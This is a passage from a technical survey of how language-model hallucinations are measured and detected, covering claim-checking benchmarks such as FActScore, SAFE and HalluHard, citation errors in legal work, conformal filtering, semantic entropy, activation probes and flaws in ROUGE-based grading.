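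Some claims can't be understood without their context. A checker has to rewrite "She won another, in chemistry, eight years later" as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" before looking it up. A program that took "she" to mean Curie's daughter Irène, who won the chemistry prize in 1935, would turn a true claim into a false one.

The evaluator then chooses which claims to check. Opinions can't be checked, and checking every factual claim may be too expensive. Random sampling reduces the number of checks but doesn't account for a claim's importance, so a patient's drug dose is as likely to be checked as the name of the hospital.

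Retrieval fails when the search misses a relevant passage, finds one about someone else with the same name, or returns a page that contains a mistake. Even with the right passage, the judge, usually another language model, can fail by relying on its own memory. It may also accept a passage because it contains the same words as the claim, for example by treating a sentence about a colleague of Curie's who died in 1944 as support for the claim about Curie.

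If every step works, the verdicts are as follows.

| Claim | Evidence in the article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Birthplace: Warsaw | Supported |
| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Same prize and year | Supported |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Same prize and year | Supported |
| Curie died in 1944 | Year of death: 1934 | Contradicted |
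| Curie kept a canary as a student | Nothing about a canary | Not found |

The hallucination rate is 20% if only the contradicted claim counts, and 40% if the canary counts too. Excluding the canary from the total gives one in four, or 25%. The model's text is the same in all three cases, so a published rate means little unless the evaluator states the counting rule. Liu and colleagues would not automatically count the canary, because their definition requires a false claim.

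Counting the supported claims in a text also assumes that all the claims are about the same thing. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) assembled paragraphs from true statements about different people who share a name. A checker that looked up each statement separately gave these paragraphs high scores, although the person they seemed to describe did not exist.

### Errors in long answers

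If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a response with 20 claims has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% chance of containing no errors, so about a third of such responses contain at least one. For 95% of them to be free of errors, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being correct.

Errors often cluster in the same response. For example, a model that confuses two people may get every date wrong. If 98% of claims are correct, a 20-claim response has 0.4 errors on average whether or not errors cluster, but fewer responses contain errors when they do. Calculating the share of responses that contain an error therefore requires knowing how errors are distributed across responses, as well as the error rate per claim.

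### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the method in *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split the biographies into atomic claims, and had annotators mark whether Wikipedia supported each relevant claim. The score is the share of supported claims, so the Curie biography would get 60%. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored about 71%. Scores were lower for more obscure people.

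Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge each claim. Its best variants estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2 percentage points. The error rate on individual claims can be higher, because a judge that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others still produces the correct average.

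*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia, and LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims, and runs up to five searches per claim before giving a verdict.

SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, compared with $4 for the annotators. But the annotations came from the FActScore study, in which people used only Wikipedia, so some of the disagreements reflect different sources rather than a mistake by either side.

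Wei and colleagues also dealt with a weakness of scoring by the share of supported claims, which is that a model can get 100% by writing one safe sentence. They chose a number K of supported claims that a reader would want, and defined recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. Their score combines this recall with precision:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

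With K = 10, the Curie biography has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.3 and a score of 0.4. Deleting the false death date and the canary would raise its precision to 1 but leave its recall at 0.3, giving a score of 0.46.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

Verification has since become much cheaper and faster. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained a small model on synthetic examples to judge whether a document supports a claim. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost, but it needs another program to find the right document. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to extract claims and judge them against supplied search results in one pass. It ran 6.6 times as fast as the multi-step pipeline it imitates. Its scores correlated with the pipeline's at 0.94 across models but 0.80 across individual responses,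 so it is better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether to release a particular answer.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic judges with two postgraduate students, who took about ten hours to check more than 120 claims about research papers. For each claim, the students and the judges assessed whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The table shows how often they agreed, with the automatic judges compared against the students' consensus.

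| Judge | Does the cited work exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student against the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three judges did worse on the question of support. SAFE's search tool returns only short snippets of each page, so it may reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. HalluHard's judge opens web pages and PDFs, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and searches again if a language model finds the evidence insufficient. This judge took about as long as the OpenAI model but cost about a third as much. The search fees for ten responses were $0.11.

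Agreement of 88% is enough to measure high error rates but not low ones. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 12% of claims, whether they are hallucinated or not. If the true hallucination rate is 30%, the measured rate will be about 35%. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate will be 13.5%, and most of the flagged claims will not be hallucinated. The comparison also covered only ten responses from one field, so agreement may differ for court opinions or medical guidelines.

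### Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks

Google DeepMind's first benchmark in this series, FACTS Grounding (Jacovi et al., 2025), gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that it must answer from the document alone. Judge models first reject any response that doesn't address the request, so a model can't score well with short, empty answers. They then pass a response only if the document supports everything in it. The original version averaged the verdicts of judges from three companies, since a judge may favour responses from its own developer's models.

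In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) and Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, expanded this test into the FACTS Benchmark Suite. The suite has an updated grounding test and three new ones, which cover factual questions answered from memory, questions that require a search tool, and questions about images. InfoQ (2026) reports that it has 3,513 examples, some of which Kaggle keeps private, so developers can't train models on them.

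In the initial results of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro came first with an overall score of 68.8%, the average of four tests. It scored 69.0% (±2.1 points) on grounding and 46.1% on images, so it must have averaged about 80% on the other two. The overall score doesn't show these differences, which matter to an operator whose system does only one of these tasks.

A grounding score of 69% can sound poor because it is measured over whole responses rather than individual claims. If every failure came from unsupported claims, and each response had 20 independent claims, 69% would correspond to 98.2% reliability per claim. The same performance could therefore be reported as an error rate of 31% per response or less than 2% per claim.

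### Citations over several turns

When a model cites its sources, an evaluator can check its claims more easily by going straight to that evidence. HalluHard uses this approach. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt outside programming asks for a citation next to each factual claim.

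In those fields, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. One example cites a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". But according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

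Under this standard, a true claim fails if the cited source doesn't fully support it, even if another source does. That helps explain why hallucination rates are so much higher on HalluHard than on LongFact, where Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models hallucinate on about 1% of claims without searching the web. HalluHard also asks about less familiar material, including research papers with 5 to 30 citations.

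The researchers tested models released between August and December 2025. To limit the cost, they used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation fields and checked up to five claims per response. Sampling makes the amount of checking similar for every model, but a model could still lower its rate by writing only safe claims. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looked for commands, packages and functions that don't exist, and marked whole responses instead of individual claims. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search.

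| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. It helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It showed no benefit for GPT-5.2-thinking in law or for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, where the rate rose slightly. With at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses per test, both increases are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that search does harm.

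The results for research questions show which errors search fixes. The paper reports how often the reference was wrong, and subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them.

| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
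| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, search removed most of the wrong references, but unsupported claims with a correct reference remained almost as common as before. Because more claims now had a correct reference, the share of those claims that were unsupported fell from 66% to 49%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

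Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the persistent errors. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they may have cited papers after seeing only a title or summary. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from citing sources that are easier to read.

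Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the fields that required citations. One cause is that models base each new answer on the whole conversation, so they repeat their earlier mistakes. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. The simulated user was also told to ask specific questions, which may be harder to answer and so may explain part of the rise. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because conversations moved from building something broad to fixing a particular function.

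HalluHard's conversations use real subjects. A benchmark made only of invented ones could make a model look more cautious than it is. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a few traces in the training data are enough to make a guess worthwhile.

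### Missing cases and misread cases

Legal research shows why we need to check separately that a source exists and that it supports a claim. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and the judge fined them $5,000. Anyone with a legal database could have found that the decisions did not exist. Discovering that a real decision doesn't support the sentence that cites it takes much longer, because someone has to read and understand the decision.

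Companies that sell legal research tools had models retrieve real documents before answering, and some advertised the results as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this claim with more than 200 questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

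In one response, LexisNexis's tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and sets out that test, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A program that checked only whether the case exists and contains the test would accept the answer. A legal checker must therefore also check whether a decision is still good law on the date of the question.

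The Stanford figures describe products from 2024 but are still cited as if they were current. Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, gives the same range of 17% to 33% for legal tools. HalluHard has newer evidence on general-purpose models and takes most of its legal questions from the Stanford study. With web search, 33% of legal claims from Claude Opus 4.5 and 36% from GPT-5.2-thinking failed. The Stanford researchers judged whole responses, while HalluHard judges single claims, so these figures don't show that newer models are worse than the 2024 tools. HalluHard's judge also rejects a citation if any detail, such as the year or page, is wrong, so some of its "wrong references" are real cases with a faulty citation.

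Retrieval can work better when a person checks the answer. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 127 law students to complete legal tasks with a retrieval-based legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. The work done with the legal tool contained about as many hallucinations as the work done without AI, while the work done with o1-preview contained more.

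*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. These cases show that many people skip even the easier of the two checks. The growth doesn't show that models invent more citations than before, since more people now use models for legal work and more judges look for the mistakes.

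### Removing claims until the rest is correct

Evidence is often too slow or expensive to collect for every answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, collect it only for a set of calibration responses, and use the results to decide which claims to delete from later ones. Their method, conformal factuality, adapts split conformal prediction:

1. Split each of n calibration responses into claims, and give each claim a confidence score, for example based on how often the model repeats it in other answers.
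2. Have people check every claim against the reference. For each response, record the highest score of any incorrect claim, or 0 if there is none.
3. Choose α, the share of responses that may still contain an error. Sort the n recorded values from low to high and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold.
4. In a new response, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold, and merge the rest into readable text.

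Suppose nine calibration responses give the values 0, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. The threshold is the eighth value, 0.62. The next table applies this threshold and the 0.50 threshold for α = 0.3 to the Curie biography. The scores are invented.

| Claim | Score | Threshold 0.62 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
| Physics prize in 1903 | 0.90 | Keep | Keep |
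| Chemistry prize in 1911 | 0.60 | Delete | Keep |
| Died in 1944 | 0.55 | Delete | Keep |
| Kept a canary | 0.20 | Delete | Delete |

The stricter threshold leaves only true claims, but it removes the true claim about the chemistry prize. The looser threshold keeps that claim but also keeps a false date of death. A better score would rank the chemistry prize well above the date, so the system could keep all three true claims without the false date.

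The guarantee follows from the same counting argument as split conformal prediction. With a probability of at least 80%, the highest-scoring incorrect claim in the new response scores no higher than the threshold, in which case the filter deletes every incorrect claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems, and obtained guarantees of 80–90% while keeping most of the original text.

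A 90% guarantee still allows one response in ten to contain an error. Higher guarantees need more data, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 calibration responses. With fewer, the only way to meet it is to delete everything. An empty response counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so an operator has to check how much text remains as well as the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on the following conditions:

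- **Similar requests:** The new request must be exchangeable with the calibration requests. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, so a threshold calibrated on five-claim biographies may be too low for 20-claim ones.
- **Correct labels:** "Correct" means whatever the people who labelled the calibration claims decided. If they accepted claims that they could not find in the reference, the canary could survive the filter without violating the guarantee.
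- **Faithful merging:** The program that joins the remaining claims must not add a new one, such as a "therefore" between two unrelated facts.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over all requests. If filtered answers are always correct for famous people but only 60% are correct for obscure people, the overall figure is still 90% when three quarters of requests concern famous people. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses this with guarantees that hold within chosen groups of requests. It also lets the promised probability vary between responses. If a 90% guarantee would require deleting almost the whole answer, the system can keep more of it and state a lower probability.

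## Detecting hallucinations without outside evidence

A system often has to decide whether to show an answer before anyone can look up the facts, so it must rely on signals from the model. It can compare several answers to the same question to see whether they disagree. It can also use the probability the model assigns to each token, or the confidence estimate the model gives when asked. Another program can examine the model's activations, the internal numbers computed between its input and its output. None of these signals includes outside evidence, so they help only if they differ between correct and incorrect answers.

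### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so a program that compares repeated answers has to compare their meanings. Farquhar and colleagues, who wanted to detect confabulations (answers that are both wrong and arbitrary), did this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers to vary.
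2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, judge this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of the probability in group c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers also tried a simpler version in which p_c is the share of the ten answers in group c, and it worked about as well.

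If the ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. It ranges from 0 when all ten answers are identical, whether they are right or wrong, to 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so their semantic entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because ordinary entropy counts every wording separately. Suppose a model answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 20% of the time. The entropy of the wordings is 1.03 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0.

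The grouping step can also make mistakes. The researchers asked for the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The year doesn't imply the exact date, so the answers went into separate groups, and the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Seven full dates and three years alone would give an entropy of 0.61 nats, not far below that of the 7–2–1 split.

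The original tests of semantic entropy, published in 2024, used six models that are now old, including Llama 2, and five sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The entropy of the wordings and a classifier trained on the model's activations both scored 0.69. P(True), which shows the model its own answers and measures the probability that the model labels the main one "true", scored 0.70. The tests counted every wrong answer as a target, including errors that a model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

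Long answers need an extra step. If the model were asked to rewrite a sentence of a biography, the new version might cover the person's job instead of their family, and the two would differ without disagreeing about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of the new answers and the original claim together. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, though 150 claims is a small test.

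SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses the same idea without computing entropy. It samples extra answers and checks whether they contradict the original. One version samples ten and uses a small entailment model to check them. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes an even simpler check that counts how often each word of the answer, or a close synonym, appears across the samples. Words that rarely appear in the samples suggest that the model would not have written the same thing again.

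### When every answer agrees

Newer work has focused on the answers with zero entropy. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations on the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The table shows the AUROC of each method for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions.

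| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, and some of them were wrong. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

A large group of tied scores limits how far a system can lower its error rate by abstaining. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have zero semantic entropy and the model gets 60 of them wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, so the selective risk is already 15%, and a looser threshold will normally raise it. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. With entropy scores alone, the system could not get its error rate down to 15% while answering a useful share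 of the questions. Combining entropy with the probe reduced the lowest achievable error rate.

The combination helped in most tests, but not consistently on the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe's estimates were less reliable. All four models were small and the questions had short answers, so results may differ for larger models and longer texts.

Sampling noise can also hide a model's uncertainty. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 35% of cases, and the semantic entropy will then be zero even though the model sometimes answers differently. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, identify this noise as a weakness of the method. Their variant also rephrases the question, which might expose errors that depend on its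 wording but would not expose a falsehood that the model repeats however the user asks.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities take almost no extra compute, because the model calculates them anyway. The usual summary is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Low perplexity means the model assigned high probability to its own wording.

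Averaging token probabilities over a sentence can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence gives a date of death, and the model assigns 99% to every token except the last digit of the year, which gets 30%. The geometric mean is still 93%. Using the lowest token probability instead would catch the doubtful digit, but it would also flag true sentences with unusual phrasing.

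An operator can instead ask the model how confident it is, which helps only if its stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with DeepSeek R1-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning. When the model answered first and then stated its confidence, it was regularly overconfident, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Forcing it to write a long chain of reasoning before answering greatly improved its stated confidence. They suggest that semantic entropy works well because sampling many answers explores more of what the model might say, and that a long chain of reasoning can cover some of the same range in a single run.

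The result seems to conflict with Mattei and Loureiro's report that written reasoning worsens calibration. The effect of written reasoning may depend on the model, or on whether researchers measure the model's stated confidence or its token probabilities.

Reasoning also gives a detector more text to compare. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* that final answers can agree even when the reasoning behind them is faulty. Their method, RACE, extracts the main steps from each sample and combines four measures: whether the reasoning agrees across samples, how much the final answers vary, whether the reasoning fits the answer, and whether the reasoning is coherent. It outperformed earlier detectors on several datasets and models. Sampling takes a lot of compute here, since each extra answer may come with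 pages of reasoning.

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues assembled 347,496 pieces of reasoning from six large reasoning models for methods that learn from examples. Each piece is labeled by whether it led to a right or wrong answer, and the problems are clinical, financial, legal and mathematical.

### Training a probe to flag invented details

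A probe needs labelled examples, but it can then score text while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities because a whole claim may not be clear until the end of a sentence, whereas a name or a date can be checked as soon as it appears. They prepared the training data as follows:

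1. They asked the model for long, detailed answers about specialist topics, famous people, research papers and court cases.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, found the entities in each answer and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinated.
3. Each token inherited the label of the entity that contained it.

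The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activations at one token, from a layer near the end of the network, and w and b are learned in training. The probe gives the token an 88% probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity if w · h + b is 2, and a 12% probability if it is −2.

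An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. This allows for cases such as "born in 2002", where only the last two digits may be wrong. Training starts by penalising errors on every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity, so the probe doesn't have to give "born in" a high score.

A more powerful version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. Unlike a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, the adapters can change its answers. Training limits these changes with a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities.

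The next table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama-3.3-70B. The training data did not include the medical answers or mathematics problems. The semantic entropy scores for long answers come from an adapted version of the method.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
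| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long factual answers, the LoRA probe detected 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, the probe would flag 72 of them correctly and 90 supported ones wrongly, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

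Errors in the labels affect both the training and these results. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. In a separate test, the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make Llama-3.3-70B abstain. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. With the probe, generation stopped and the system returned "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

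A probe for invented entities can also miss false relationships between real ones. For example, "Albert Einstein shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" is false, but Einstein and the prize are both real. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probe learned to catch some of these errors.

More complex probes have followed. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a linear probe misses more complicated patterns, replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, and reports better detection of hallucinated tokens. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, introduced DRIFT, which measures how activations change between four layers in the upper part of the network. On HaluBench, a set of mixed questions, DRIFT did about as well as SAPLMA, a simpler probe from 2023, with both reaching an AUROC of about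 0.91.

### Do probes transfer to new topics and models?

Obeso and colleagues' probes did well on medical and mathematical text that they had not been trained on. The length of the training text mattered more than its subject. On short trivia answers, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

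The probes also worked on text from other models. The researchers ran one model's answers through a second model and applied the second model's probe. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text the second model had written itself. A company could therefore use an open model to check a closed model's output, though both models would have to be run.

The second model has no access to the first one's uncertainty, so its probe must be using clues in the text or the second model's own knowledge. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, which fits the idea that the checking model's knowledge matters. However, the larger models also had larger LoRA adapters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

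Farquhar and colleagues had less success with a trained classifier, which got worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. They trained it on 400 questions at a time, while Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers from five models. This may explain part of the difference in results.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Activations can help predict hallucinations partly because they differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models, using questions about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

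They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. Some patterns appeared almost only with known entities and others almost only with unknown ones, across all four types. The "known" pattern was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" pattern for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To find out whether these patterns affect what the model says, the researchers changed them directly. They asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type:

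- Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse almost every question.
- Removing the "unknown" pattern greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model invented an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

Strengthening the "unknown" pattern also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. It reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which normally retrieve the facts connected with it. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

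In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" patterns is active by default and pushes the model towards apologising. If the question contains a familiar name, "known entity" patterns suppress that group, and the model answers. Claude answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" patterns for Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random.

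The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not have the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" patterns, even though the model did not have the right title. Suppressing the "known" patterns eventually made Claude refuse to answer.

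This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" patterns was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and changes had to be very large compared with normal activity to have interesting effects. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a follow-up posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for the mechanism in languages other than English. It found that steering still worked in Arabic, even where the model's knowledge was wrong, such as when the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

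An operator could use patterns like these to detect hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an earlier Gemma model that was active before wrong answers and in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The model's own statements were less useful. The smaller Gemma 2 model leaned towards "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, even if it didn't know the entity.

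### How weak grading inflated detector scores

To evaluate these detectors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer is commonly counted as a hallucination if its ROUGE score is below 0.3.

The rule penalises correct answers for being longer than the reference. Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference is "Portugal". The answer "Fado is the national music of Portugal" contains the only reference word, so its recall is 1. But only one of its seven words matches, so its precision is 1/7. The combined score is 0.25, and the rule classifies this correct answer as a hallucination.

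*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgment on 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge disagreed. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels and 74% of the GPT-4o-mini judge's. Including many disputed answers makes ROUGE look worse than a random sample would, but ROUGE is still a poor standard for detecting errors.

The researchers then graded six detectors by both methods. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches.

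| Detector | Graded by ROUGE | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore (variation in activations across answers) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Not every score was inflated. For Llama 3.1 8B, the better grading raised the scores of perplexity and semantic entropy by about 0.01, averaged over three datasets. Semantic entropy was the most stable detector overall.

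Answer length explains much of the inflation. Several detectors respond to length, and ROUGE marks long answers as wrong, so the two agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are correct. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times added no information but raised one detector's AUROC under ROUGE from 0.85 to 0.96.

Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the better grading, so length is a real but crude signal that a new detector should at least outperform. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

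These findings do not undermine every earlier result. Farquhar and colleagues checked their automatic grading against human judgments. Obeso and colleagues used web search to label individual entities within an answer, so answer length cannot explain why their probe separates supported from hallucinated entities in the same text.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a different flaw in the test data. Four of the six datasets they examined put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. A program that compared only the words of the answers, without a language model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these datasets and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three. A detector can therefore score well on such data without measuring the model's uncertainty.

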